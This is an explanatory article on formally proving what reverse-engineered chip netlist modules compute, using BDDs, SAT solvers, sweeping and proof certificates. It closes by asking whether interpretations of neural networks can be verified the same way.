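# Formal equivalence checking of recovered hardware modules, and whether neural networks allow exact verification

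## What does it mean to prove what a recovered circuit does?

Formal equivalence checking uses a computer to prove that two digital circuits compute the same function. Chip designers use it to check that an optimised design still does what the original did. Engineers who reverse-engineer somebody else's chip use it to prove or disprove their idea of what a block of logic computes. The proof covers every input the block could receive, which testing can do only for small blocks.

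### Gates, netlists and missing modules

The basic working part of a digital chip is the gate, which takes in one or more bits and outputs one bit by a fixed rule. An AND gate outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one input is 1, and a two-input XOR gate when its inputs differ. An inverter turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Wires carry the output of one gate to the inputs of others. In combinational logic, such as an adder, the output depends only on the present inputs. Any combinational circuit can be built from two-input AND gates and inverters, and *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) uses netlists made only of these two kinds of gate.

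Sequential logic also depends on stored state. It contains memory elements, mostly flip-flops, each of which holds one bit and can take a new value at each tick of the chip's clock. A three-bit counter needs three flip-flops and some combinational logic that computes the next count from the current one. The same input can give a different output a moment later because the count has changed.

A netlist is a list of logic gates and memory elements and the wires between them. *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering* (Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) compares it to a circuit diagram of the entire design. A netlist is hard to read, though, because it has no record of the design's modules, the blocks that each do one job, such as an adder or a counter, and its wires usually have no helpful names.

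People recover netlists from finished chips to check chips from untrusted factories, find stolen designs, study competitors and look for security holes, according to *HAL* (Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper on an open-source tool for analysing netlists. Thieves and attackers can use the same methods. One worry behind much of the defensive work is the hardware Trojan, malicious logic that someone has slipped into a design.

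Extracting the netlist is physical work that usually destroys the chip. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the usual route. Engineers strip the package, often with acid, remove the chip's layers one by one, photograph each with an electron microscope and stitch the pictures together. Software then identifies the transistors and wiring. For a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that takes its function from a configuration file, engineers can take the easier route of decoding that file.

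Neither route recovers the modules. A designer writes in a hardware description language, with named modules and ordinary integers, and a synthesis program turns that text into gates. In *Stealing Maggie's Secrets*, Klix, Albartus and colleagues (2023) recovered a signal-processing design from an FPGA in the iPhone 7. The difficulties they list come mostly from what synthesis discards, including the module boundaries and the information about which bits make up a number and in what order. The synthesis program may also merge logic across the old boundaries or duplicate groups of gates, depending on its timing and area limits. Their netlist was small, with 5,046 gates by their count, including 1,342 flip-flops. Albartus and colleagues say large modern chips have millions of elements.

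### Cutting out, guessing, proving

An engineer who wants to know what a piece of the netlist does has three separate things to do.

The engineer must first cut out a candidate block. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze et al., 2013) describes algorithms that "carve out" portions of the netlist, for example by looking for the same small function repeated in a row, as it is in an adder. The engineer then guesses the block's function. The guess must also specify which wire carries which bit of which number, because a checker needs this correspondence. *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* (Azriel, Speith et al., 2021) notes that without it, somebody has to try all the permutations, which is an exponential task by itself.

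The remaining step is to prove that the guess about the circuit's function is correct. On the iPhone chip, Klix and colleagues assembled candidate blocks around chains of carry gates, then used a solver to check each block against models such as A + B.

Cutting and guessing don't have to be reliable, so engineers can use heuristics, machine learning or intuition for both. A bad cut or guess wastes time, but it cannot produce a false result as long as the proof step is reliable.

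The proof is about the netlist, however, and the netlist may be wrong. Klix and colleagues found 36 wires with a missing source or destination, and later had to repair them by hand. Karadağ and colleagues complain that almost all published algorithms for netlist analysis assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic when the netlist comes from photographs. If the software misread a wire, the engineer may have a valid proof about a circuit that is not in the chip. A proof that a block adds two numbers also doesn't explain why the designer wanted the sum. Experts still have to work that out manually.

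### A statement about every input

Call the function of the recovered block f and the guessed function g. The claim to prove is

for all x, f(x) = g(x),

where x runs over every combination of input bits. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, use the same definition: two combinational designs are equivalent if and only if their outputs are identical for every possible input. An input on which the two functions differ is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim.

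A small case shows how a proof can cover all inputs without listing them. In one column of binary addition there are two bits, a and b, and a carry c from the column before. The column sends a carry onward when at least two of the three are 1, so the textbook function is

g = (a AND b) OR (b AND c) OR (c AND a).

Suppose the gates in the netlist compute something that looks different:

f = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)).

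If a and b are equal, the XOR is 0 and f is a. In this case g is also a, because its last two terms can be 1 only when a is 1. If a and b differ, the XOR is 1 and f is c. In g, a AND b is then 0, one of the last two terms is c and the other is 0, so g is also c. These two cases cover all eight inputs, so f and g are equivalent.

The wrong guess h = (a AND b) OR c agrees with f on seven of the eight inputs and differs only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. Someone who tested four of the eight inputs at random would have an even chance of missing the error.

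With eight inputs, one can try them all. But an adder for two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits, so it has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, possible inputs. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 585 years. A trillion random tests would be more realistic, but if only one input were bad, they would have about a 1 in 18 million chance of finding it.

An accidental bug that affects one input in 10^19 often hardly matters, but a Trojan triggered just as rarely does, because its author chooses the trigger so that ordinary tests will not hit it. Speith and colleagues describe a Trojan in a cryptographic unit that leaks the secret key when one particular plaintext arrives. Shen and colleagues note that simulation can raise confidence in a design but cannot completely rule out such malicious logic.

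For sequential logic, the claim is about sequences of inputs. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) describes a sequential circuit by its stored bits, their starting values, and a formula for each bit that gives its next value from the present state and inputs. Two such circuits are equivalent if their outputs agree under all possible input sequences. A sequence can have any length, but in principle it is enough to check a finite number of them, because the shortest sequence that exposes a difference never takes the two circuits through the same combination of stored values twice. It therefore has at most as many steps as there are combinations. If the two circuits have 20 flip-flops in total, that limit is about a million steps, and there are far too many sequences of that length for a computer to try.

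A common shortcut is to treat the stored bits as extra inputs and their next values as extra outputs, which leaves only combinational logic. If the two designs store the same bits and start in the same state, proving that this logic is equivalent is enough to prove that the designs are equivalent. The check can also fail on designs that behave identically from outside, because they may store their state differently or differ only in states that neither ever reaches.

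### What a verifier can promise

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or disprove a claim such as "for all x, f(x) = g(x)". It is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

Soundness and completeness are separate properties. A program that tests a million random inputs and then reports that the two functions are equal is unsound. One that tries every input is both sound and complete, but it needs those 585 years on the 32-bit adder. One that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. Some practical tools deliberately give up completeness. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes specialised solvers for comparing logic circuits that return "unknown" when given a layout they do not support.

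Probably no verifier can be sound, complete and always fast, because deciding whether two combinational logic circuits differ on some input is NP-complete. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. Here the certificate is a counterexample, an input on which the two logic circuits differ, and a computer can check it by running both on that input and comparing the outputs. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it quickly, so a fast method for this one would give a fast method for all of them.

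Equivalence is the same question with the yes and no answers swapped, so every "no" has a short certificate, which is an input on which the two circuits differ. This puts the problem in the class coNP, and it is coNP-complete because every other problem in coNP can be translated into it. An engineer can show that a guess is wrong with one such input, but showing that it is right requires a proof, and nobody knows a kind of proof that is guaranteed to be short for every pair of equivalent logic circuits.

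The "probably" depends on the P versus NP problem, which Maier (2026) describes in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*. If a computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem, can it always find a solution quickly too? Most researchers believe the answer is no. On 28 November 2026, Basu and Sabin still treated the problem as unsolved (2026, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*). Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of the VP≠VNP conjecture, which Aaronson calls a central algebraic analogue of P≠NP (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

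All of this concerns the worst case. That a class of problems is coNP-complete does not make any particular adder hard to check.

### Neural networks and their interpreters

A neural network is also a function built from many small parts, but they work on numbers instead of bits. In the simplest kind of network, these parts are neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear step to the sum. In networks that verifiers handle exactly, the usual step is the ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A layer therefore turns a list of numbers x into ReLU(Wx + b), where W holds the weights and b the constants, and the next layer takes the result as its input. Language models also contain other kinds of steps.

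A training procedure adjusts a neural network's weights until the network does well on examples. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design this procedure but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out those mechanisms. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach some other practical goal.

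As in hardware reverse engineering, a researcher studying a neural network breaks it into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests the hypothesis. A subgraph said to be responsible for some behaviour is called a network circuit here, to distinguish it from the logic circuits of hardware.

Dividing a trained network into modules is harder than dividing a chip. A chip's modules existed in the designer's code until synthesis removed them, but a trained network may never have had modules that a person would recognise. Sharkey and colleagues report that single neurons, and even whole layers, do not seem to be natural units, and that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Guessing what a module does is also harder, because training can produce methods that no engineer would think of. For example, a small network learned to do modular addition, the arithmetic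 of clock faces, using Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

But the two fields differ most in how they check their hypotheses. Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability researchers have commonly confused hypotheses with conclusions, and that several convincing interpretations later turned out to be false. They recommend a range of checks, such as whether a hypothesis predicts how strongly a part responds to new inputs, or what happens when someone disables it. In one case, researchers replaced the curve detectors in an image network with simple handmade parts. These are serious tests but not proofs, because none of them covers every input.

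In principle, we can prove what a group of neurons computes. For example, if two neurons together compute ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), we might guess that the result is the absolute value of x. If x is 0 or more, the first term is x and the second is 0. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and the second is −x. These two cases prove the guess for every real number.

A trained network is unlikely to be this tidy. Training might well produce ReLU(1.03x) + ReLU(−0.98x), which equals the absolute value of x only at 0, though most people would still say it roughly computes the absolute value. Someone has to define how close is close enough before there is a statement to prove. Each additional ReLU can also double the number of cases.

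Someone interpreting a neural network guesses what a part of it computes, as an engineer does with a netlist. The engineer can usually then prove that the guess is right for every input. Can the person interpreting the network do the same?

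## How do decision diagrams and SAT solvers prove two logic circuits equal?

The proof for the carry bit needed only two cases, depending on whether a and b were equal, but somebody had to notice that split. A program needs a method that works on any pair of logic circuits without such help. Binary decision diagrams (BDDs) put both functions into a form in which equal functions look identical. SAT solvers search for an input on which the functions differ, and can prove that there is none. Modern equivalence checkers mostly rely on SAT solvers and break a large comparison into many small ones.

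Some shorthand makes the steps easier to follow. Below, ab means a AND b, a + b means a OR b, a ⊕ b means a XOR b, and ¬a means NOT a. The two versions of the carry bit are then

g = ab + bc + ca and f = ab + c(a ⊕ b).

### Binary decision diagrams

To build a BDD, fix an order for the variables, say a, b, c, and split the function on each in turn. Any Boolean function F satisfies

F = ¬a·F₀ + a·F₁,

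where F₀ is what remains of F when a is 0 and F₁ is what remains when a is 1. For g, setting a to 0 leaves bc, and setting a to 1 leaves b + c. Splitting these on b and then on c produces a tree with one node that tests a, two that test b, four that test c, and eight end points that hold the outputs. So far this is only the truth table drawn as a tree, and it doubles in size with every extra variable.

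Two rules shrink the tree without changing the function:

1. If two nodes test the same variable and lead to the same places, merge them. Merge end points with the same value too.
2. If both branches of a node lead to the same place, remove the node, because its test makes no difference.

In the tree for g, the eight end points merge into a single 0 and a single 1. When a and b are both 0, the output is 0 whatever c is, so that test of c is removed. When a and b are both 1, the output is always 1, so that test is removed too. The two remaining tests of c are identical, so they merge into one.

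Four decision nodes are left. The top node tests a, and each of its branches leads to a node that tests b. If a is 0, b = 0 leads to the output 0 and b = 1 leads to a node that tests c. If a is 1, b = 0 leads to that same c node and b = 1 leads to the output 1. The shared c node outputs the value of c.

Starting from f instead of g gives the same four nodes with the same connections, because every Boolean function has only one fully reduced diagram once the variable order is fixed. Bryant proved this in 1986 in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*.

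The proof starts with constant functions and works up to functions of more variables. A constant function has only one reduced diagram, a single end point. For any other function, let x be the first variable in the order that affects the output. The top node must test x, because testing an earlier variable would be redundant, and if the node tested a later one, x could not be tested below it. The two branches must then lead to reduced diagrams for the function with x = 0 and the function with x = 1. Both functions depend on fewer variables, so by the same argument each has only one reduced diagram, and the merging rule leaves only one way to join them. Without a fixed order, the argument fails because one diagram could test a at the top node and another could test b.

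A program can now check equality easily by comparing the two graphs node by node, starting with the top nodes, then their 0-branches, then their 1-branches, and so on down. The diagram of the earlier wrong guess, h = ab + c, has only three decision nodes, fewer than the diagram of g, so h and g are different functions. To find where they differ, the program builds the diagram of g ⊕ h and follows any path to the output 1. The only such path is a = 0, b = 0, c = 1, the counterexample found before. The program can also use this diagram to count exactly how many inputs make the two functions differ, in time proportional to the diagram's size.

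Practical programs start with one-node diagrams for the inputs rather than the full tree, which would already be too big for a 64-input adder. They go through the netlist gate by gate, combining the diagrams at each gate's inputs into one for its output. Bryant's procedure, Apply, does this with the same splitting as before. To OR ab with c(a ⊕ b), it sets a to 0 in both, which leaves 0 and bc, and combines those. It then sets a to 1, which leaves b and c·¬b, and combines those by splitting on b. Apply stores the result for each pair of nodes it combines, so its work grows at most with the product of the two diagram sizes, though the diagrams themselves can still get huge.

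### The order of the variables

How big they get can depend heavily on the order. The carry bit cannot show this, because it treats its three inputs alike and every order gives the same shape. Bryant's example is

x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + …,

which is 1 when both members of some pair are 1. With n pairs in the order x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and so on, the diagram has 2n + 2 nodes, counting the two end points. If the order takes the first member of every pair and then all the second members, it has 2^(n+1). Three pairs need 8 nodes in the good order and 16 in the bad one. For 32 pairs the numbers are 66 and about 8.6 billion.

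Bryant explains the gap by imagining a machine that reads the inputs one at a time in the chosen order. If the two members of each pair come together, the machine has to store only whether some earlier pair was complete and, halfway through a pair, the last bit it read. If all the first members come before any of their partners, it has to store every first member. A BDD can store information only as a position in the graph, so it needs a separate position for each of the 2^n possible combinations of those bits.

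Variable order has the same effect on adders. Bryant (1992), in *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams*, notes that the diagram for any output bit grows linearly if the order alternates between the bits of the two numbers, and exponentially if all the bits of one number come first. Finding the best order is a coNP-complete problem, although people and simple heuristics can often find a good enough one. A bad order cannot produce a wrong answer, but it can use up the computer's memory before the check finishes. For some functions, including the middle output bits of a multiplier, the diagram grows exponentially under every order.

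### From two circuits to one formula

The SAT approach starts with a miter, a combined circuit that feeds both logic circuits the same inputs and XORs each pair of corresponding outputs. If there are several pairs, it ORs the results. The miter outputs 1 exactly when the circuits disagree, so the checker must determine whether any input makes it output 1. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the standard way to check logic equivalence.

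A SAT solver usually takes its problem as a list of clauses. A clause is an OR of variables and negated variables, such as (¬x + y), and the solver must find values that make every clause true at once. To turn a circuit into clauses, the checker gives every wire its own variable and writes down a few clauses for each gate. For an AND gate z = xy they are

(¬z + x)(¬z + y)(¬x + ¬y + z).

The first two clauses allow z to be 1 only when x and y are both 1, and the third forces z to be 1 when they are. The size of this encoding, called the Tseitin encoding, grows in proportion to the number of gates, whereas rewriting the whole circuit as clauses over the inputs alone can take exponentially many clauses.

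For the carry bit, the first circuit has wires p = ab, q = bc and r = ca, and its output is g = p + q + r. The second has wires s = ab, d = a ⊕ b and t = cd, and its output is f = s + t. The miter's output is m = f ⊕ g, and one extra clause sets m to 1. The full formula has 31 clauses over 12 variables. With m fixed at 1, the clauses of the final XOR gate reduce to (f + g)(¬f + ¬g), so exactly one of f and g must be 1.

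### Learning from dead ends

Nearly all practical SAT solvers use conflict-driven clause learning. *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers* (Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik, 2008) describes it as a backtracking search with some important additions. The solver tries a value for a variable, derives the consequences, and backtracks if it reaches a contradiction.

A SAT solver works out what follows mostly by unit propagation. If every term but one in a clause is already false, the last one has to be true. That new value may leave another clause with only one term that can make it true, and the solver continues until nothing more follows.

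Suppose the solver first tries a = 1 in the carry miter, which forces no other variable. It then tries b = 1. Now the clause (¬a + ¬b + p) forces p to be 1, and the matching clause for s forces s to be 1. These values force g and f to be 1, which violates the clause (¬f + ¬g), so the solver has reached a conflict.

A basic backtracking program would now try b = 0. A clause-learning solver first works out why the conflict happened, using resolution, a rule that derives (A + B) from (x + A) and (¬x + B). It starts with the violated clause (¬f + ¬g). The clause (¬s + f) forced f = 1, and resolving the two gives (¬s + ¬g). The clause (¬p + g) forced g = 1, and resolving with it gives (¬s + ¬p). Resolving with the clauses that forced s and p gives (¬a + ¬b), which means that no counterexample has a and b both equal to 1. The solver adds this clause to its list so that it doesn't repeat the mistake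 elsewhere in the search.

With a still at 1, the new clause forces b to be 0. The solver guesses c = 1, finds that f and g are again both 1, and can learn (¬a + ¬c). This clause forces c to be 0, so f and g are both 0, which violates (f + g). This contradiction depends only on the guess a = 1, so the solver learns the one-term clause ¬a. The search with a = 0 proceeds similarly until it reaches a contradiction with no guess left to undo. The solver then reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

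Learned clauses matter much more when there are thousands of guesses. In a worked example by Marques-Silva and colleagues, a conflict at the fifth level of guesses yields a clause that involves only the fifth and second levels, so the solver can jump back to the second without trying alternatives at the third and fourth. Learning never removes a solution, because each learned clause follows from existing clauses.

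The GRASP solver introduced much of this in the mid-1990s, and Chaff later made it much faster. Marques-Silva and Malik (2018) write in *Propositional SAT Solving* that such solvers can often handle industrial problems with tens of thousands or even millions of variables. They also describe solvers that search at random. These can find a counterexample quickly but cannot prove that none exists, so an equivalence checker cannot depend on them alone.

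Propagation works better through AND gates than through XOR gates. If one input of an AND gate is 0, the output is 0 whatever the other input is. An XOR gate's output remains unknown until both inputs are known, so a solver may have to guess nearly every input of a long XOR chain before it can deduce any other value. Zhu and colleagues deal with this before the solver starts by treating XOR gates as linear equations and simplifying them with Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving simultaneous equations.

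### Why "unsatisfiable" covers every input

The solver's answer covers all eight inputs of the carry bit, even though the solver did not try them one by one. Any input to the two circuits gives every wire a definite value, and those values satisfy all the gate clauses because the clauses describe how the gates behave. If the input were a counterexample, the miter would output 1, so the values would also satisfy the extra clause and the whole formula would be satisfiable. If the formula is unsatisfiable, there is therefore no counterexample, and f(x) = g(x) for all x.

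This argument relies on the solver being right, and modern solvers are intricate programs. A "satisfiable" answer is easy to check, because it comes with a counterexample. For an "unsatisfiable" answer, the solver can write its learned clauses to a file as a certificate. A complete certificate for the carry miter needs only six lines:

1. (¬a + ¬b)
2. (¬a + ¬c)
3. ¬a
4. (¬b + ¬c)
5. ¬b
6. the empty clause, which is always false

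A separate program can check each line by assuming that it is false and applying unit propagation to the original clauses and the lines above. For line 1, it sets a and b to 1 and reaches the conflict described earlier. Line 6 leaves nothing to assume, but lines 3 and 5 already fix a and b at 0. This makes f and g both 0, so the clauses contradict each other. The checker makes no guesses and uses none of the solver's heuristics, so it can be small.

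Real certificates use richer formats such as DRAT, DPR and VeriPB. In the setup that *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* describes, one program fills in the details that the solver left out, and a second, formally verified program checks the result. People can therefore use solvers they have no reason to trust. An AI coding agent wrote the paper's solvers from scratch, and a solver assembled from over a hundred of them won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition. Checking takes time, so the solvers' average speedup over the best of four earlier competition winners fell from 12 times to 5 times when checking was included.

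A certificate covers only the clauses, so it cannot reveal a mistake in translating the netlist into them.

### SAT sweeping

SAT sweeping uses similarities between the two circuits that a solver often fails to exploit when given the whole miter at once. It searches for internal wires that compute the same function, proves them equal one pair at a time, and merges them. This may leave little to prove at the outputs.

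Most sweeping programs first convert both circuits to AND gates and inverters and remove the obvious duplicates by structural hashing. Whenever the program adds a gate, it looks in a table for an existing gate with the same inputs and reuses any it finds. In the carry example, this merges the two copies of ab.

The program next simulates the miter on some random inputs and groups wires whose values have matched on every input so far. Suppose it tries the five inputs 001, 100, 011, 101 and 110, where the digits are the values of a, b and c. The outputs f and g match on all five, so they form a group. Two internal wires, bc + ca in the first circuit and c(a ⊕ b) in the second, also match on all five and form a second group. No other wires match.

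The program then works from the inputs towards the outputs and gives the SAT solver a small miter for each pair in a group. It starts with the internal wires, bc + ca and c(a ⊕ b). The solver finds that they differ when a, b and c are all 1, which makes the first wire 1 and the second 0. The program runs this counterexample through the whole miter and splits every group whose members differ on it. This separates the internal wires but leaves f and g together, because ab is 1 and makes both outputs 1. The solver then proves that f and g are equal, and the program merges them.

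In a longer adder, the next column has input bits a′ and b′. The first circuit computes its carry as a′b′ + b′g + ga′, and the second as a′b′ + f(a′ ⊕ b′). Since f and g are now the same wire, this is the original problem with that wire in place of c, and the solver can prove the carries equal without using the logic of the first column. A 32-bit adder therefore needs 32 small proofs about its carries instead of one large proof about 64 inputs.

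However, ignoring the logic behind a merged wire can cause false alarms. Suppose a checker treats ab, a + b and a ⊕ b as independent inputs while comparing ab + c(a + b) with ab + c(a ⊕ b). Both formulas are correct for the carry, but the checker will report a difference when c and a + b are 1 and the other two wires are 0. No values of a and b produce that combination, because whenever a + b is 1, either ab or a ⊕ b is also 1. To rule out such cases, the checker has to put some of the earlier logic back.

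Sweeping programs also limit how long the solver spends on each pair. If the solver runs out of time, the program leaves the two wires separate and moves on. Leaving them separate makes the final comparison harder but cannot make it wrong, because the program merges only pairs it has proved equal.

### From BDD sweeping to clauses

According to Reda and Salem's *Combinational Equivalence Checking using Boolean Satisfiability and Binary Decision Diagrams*, Berman and Trevillyan were the first to simplify miters by finding equal internal wires, in 1989, but their method produced false alarms. Others soon tried different ways of avoiding these, many based on BDDs.

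*Robust Boolean Reasoning for Equivalence Checking and Functional Property Verification* (Kuehlmann, Paruthi and colleagues, 2002) describes a mature version called BDD sweeping. The program builds diagrams outwards from the inputs, always working on the smallest one next. Each function has only one diagram, so if two wires compute the same function, they share a diagram. When the program finds such a pair, it merges the wires and applies structural hashing again to everything downstream. In a small example from the paper, merging two internal pairs is enough for hashing to show that the outputs are equal, so the program never builds a diagram for the full miter.

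The program sets aside any diagram that exceeds a size limit. It alternates between sweeping and a SAT search on the output, and raises the limits for both each round. It also starts new diagrams from wires in the middle of the circuit. If one of these diagrams suggests a difference, the program substitutes the logic that drives those wires to check whether the difference is real.

Fast clause-learning solvers made it practical to do the internal comparisons with SAT instead. In *Improvements to Combinational Equivalence Checking* (2006), Mishchenko, Chatterjee and colleagues adapted a clause-based solver to make its guesses near the part of the circuit it was already working on. They also simplified the miter with quick logic synthesis between SAT attempts. A single pass of this process solved one industrial miter that had remained unsolved after hours of work.

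Their other change was to get more out of each counterexample. When the solver finds one, the program also simulates the inputs that differ from it in a single bit. If any of these split more groups, it tries their neighbours too. On miters where most of the time went into refuting false matches, this roughly halved the number of solver calls that ended in a counterexample. Mishchenko and colleagues did not know why it worked so well, but guessed that functions that look alike under random simulation tend to differ on inputs that are close together.

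These programs need a circuit to sweep, and they have to coordinate a simulator, a hashing table and a solver. *Clausal Equivalence Sweeping* (Biere, Fazekas and colleagues, 2024) moved the sweeping inside the SAT solver Kissat, which works only on clauses. Kissat picks a variable and copies up to 32,768 nearby clauses into a much smaller solver called Kitten. Kitten looks for variables that must have a fixed value and pairs that must be equal. Anything it proves from those few clauses also holds for the full formula, so Kissat can use it to simplify the whole problem. Most candidates turn out to be false, and over 90% of Kitten's queries found an assignment that refuted one.

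Biere and colleagues tested this by comparing hardware designs with optimised versions of themselves. On 341 such miters from 2012, Kissat solved 329 without sweeping and 336 with it, while ABC, a leading circuit-based tool from Berkeley, solved 335. On 324 miters from 2020, sweeping raised Kissat's total only from 305 to 309, while ABC solved 320. On these tests, clause-level sweeping is therefore close to the circuit-based version but does not replace it.

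Doing all of the reasoning inside one solver makes certificates easier to get, because the solver can record it as one proof. With proof recording on, Kissat solved 335 of the 2012 miters, and a separate program confirmed 331 of those proofs within the limits of the test. It also confirmed all 309 proofs from the 2020 set.

Certificates are still unusual for circuits with memory. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* reports no other dedicated equivalence checker that produces them, and attributes this to the way existing tools combine several engines and restructure the circuit. Its certificates are inductive invariants, which are statements about the stored bits of both designs. A certificate checker needs to confirm that the invariant holds when the circuits start, that it holds after any clock tick if it held before, and that the outputs agree whenever it holds. By induction,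 the outputs then agree for input sequences of any length.

For example, one design might store two bits and then AND them, while the other ANDs them first and stores only the result. Their flip-flops do not match up, so the shortcut of treating stored bits as extra inputs fails. The invariant "the single stored bit equals the AND of the other two" proves the designs equivalent if it holds at the start. To find such invariants, the program simulates both designs, assumes that wires are equal if they always had the same value, and drops any assumption that a later run disproves.

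## How are these proofs applied to modules recovered from a chip?

The equivalence checkers described so far start from two complete circuits. An engineer with a recovered netlist has only one, so the second has to come from a library of reference modules such as adders, decoders and counters. Subramanyan and colleagues built a tool for an analyst who has the netlist and a datasheet, but no source code and no trusted copy of the chip. The tool uses the wiring to find candidate blocks for each type of module, then uses BDDs, a SAT solver or a solver for quantified formulas to compare what each block computes with the reference.

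Some of these checks compare a block with a reference on every input, while weaker ones only test properties that any module of that type must have.

### Small blocks, whatever the order of their inputs

Most arithmetic hardware repeats a small block once per bit. To find these blocks, the tool lists each gate's cuts, which are small sets of wires that fully determine the gate's output. For the carry bit f = ab + c(a ⊕ b), the three inputs a, b and c form a cut, and so do the two wires that feed the final OR gate. The tool lists every cut of up to six wires, an average of 15 to 35 per gate; larger cuts are far more numerous.

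A function of six inputs has a truth table of only 64 rows, so it is easy to compare two such functions on every input. The role of each wire is unknown, so the tool puts two functions in the same group if reordering the inputs of one makes it equal to the other. For example, ab + c and bc + a belong together. Six inputs have only 720 possible orders. If a group matches a library function such as ab + bc + ca, every gate in the group computes that function of the wires in its cut. The match holds for all values of those wires, including combinations that the rest of the chip never produces.

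The tool then joins matching blocks into larger modules. If the carry output of each block is an input of the next, the chain is an adder or a subtractor. A one-bit multiplexer computes sa + ¬sb, which outputs a when s is 1 and b when s is 0. Several multiplexers with the same s select between two multi-bit numbers. In one test design, a floating-point unit, this step found 37 adders and subtractors and 140 multiplexers.

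The joined blocks also show which wires together carry a number, or "word". To follow a word through the netlist, the tool marks each of its bits D, meaning either 0 or 1, and marks wires with unknown values X. It then tries settings of nearby control wires, up to three at a time, and computes the gate outputs. For example, D AND 1 is D, and 0 AND X is 0. If every wire in another group comes out as D or its inverse, the word reaches that group under that setting. Because D stands for both values, one run covers every value of the word.

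### Blocks with side inputs

When a module has more than six inputs per output bit or no clean repeating pattern, the tool extracts all the logic between two input words and an output word and compares the whole block with a reference. This is difficult because extra wires, called side inputs, often enter the block and select which operation it performs.

Suppose a block takes two 8-bit numbers, a and b, and one side input, y. If y is 1, it inverts every bit of b. It then adds a, b and y and keeps the lowest eight bits. The result is a + b when y = 0 and a − b when y = 1. The subtraction works because inverting a number's bits and adding 1 negates it in two's complement. If the engineer guesses "subtractor" and builds an ordinary miter with y left free, the solver returns a counterexample with y = 0, although the guess is right for y = 1.

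The engineer needs to know whether some setting of the side inputs makes the block match the reference on all data. With C for the recovered block, R for the reference, X for the data inputs and Y for the side inputs, the claim is

∃Y ∀X: C(X, Y) = R(X).

This is a quantified Boolean formula with two levels, "there exists" and then "for all". An ordinary SAT solver handles only "there exists", but repeated calls to one can solve the whole formula. The procedure guesses a setting of Y and uses the solver to check the miter with that setting fixed. If the solver finds a counterexample, the procedure discards every setting that gives the wrong answer on it and guesses again. In the example, y = 0 fails on a = 0, b = 1, where the block outputs 1 and a subtractor outputs 255. The setting y = 1 gives 255 on that input, so the procedure keeps it, and a second call proves that it has no counterexample.

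The order of the quantifiers matters because, if Y could depend on X, a block that copied eight side inputs to its output would match every 8-bit function. For any a and b, one could set the side inputs to the function's output.

Subramanyan and colleagues used this method on the oc8051, an open-source version of the 8051 microcontroller. It identified the 8-bit arithmetic logic unit (ALU) and matched it to addition, subtraction, rotation and negation, each under a different setting of the side inputs. They could not have found the ALU by joining small blocks. They knew from the processor's instruction set which operations to look for and how wide the numbers were. They write that a completely general ALU detector would be hard to build, since these details vary from design to design.

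A match of this kind proves what the block does under one setting. It does not show what the block does under other settings, or whether the rest of the chip ever produces the setting the solver found.

The formula also assumes that the engineer knows which data wire carries which bit. Malik (2015), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans*, extends it to cover an unknown order p of the data inputs:

∃p ∃Y ∀X: C(p(X), Y) = R(X).

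The 16 bits of two 8-bit numbers can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways, so practical tools use clues to narrow the choice. Klix and colleagues counted how many output bits each input bit can affect. In an adder, the lowest input bit can affect all of them, while the highest usually affects only one.

### Decoders, memories and counters

A decoder takes a binary number and turns on the output wire with that number. A two-bit decoder has the outputs ¬a¬b, ¬ab, a¬b and ab. The tool looks for groups of wires that depend on exactly the same inputs, builds a BDD for each output zᵢ, and checks that

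zᵢ is not always 0, for every i, and zᵢzⱼ is always 0, for every pair i ≠ j.

In a decoder, each output can be high, but no two can be high together. Both conditions are easy to check once the program has built the binary decision diagrams (BDDs), because a function that is always 0 has a BDD with a single end point. For the two-bit decoder, the program checks four outputs and six pairs of outputs.

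This proof covers every input, but it is weaker than a proof of equivalence with a textbook decoder. For example, the outputs ab and a ⊕ b pass the check because both depend on a and b, each can be 1, and they are never 1 together, but no two-bit decoder has a ⊕ b as an output. The check also does not determine which number turns on which wire.

The tool checks register files, the small memories inside processors, in a similar way. For the write logic, it proves that every word can receive new data and that no two words can do so at once. For the read logic, it proves that each address brings exactly one stored bit to the output and that every stored bit has such an address. In the floating-point unit, it found a register file of 32 words with 32 bits each.

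Counters need a check on their next-state functions, the formulas that give each flip-flop's next value. In an up-counter, a bit flips when all the lower bits are 1. Let q be the present value of the bit and L the AND of all the lower bits. If the counter also has a reset r, an enable signal e and a signal s that forces the bits to 1, the next value of the bit is

¬r·e·(L ⊕ q) + ¬r·¬e·q + s.

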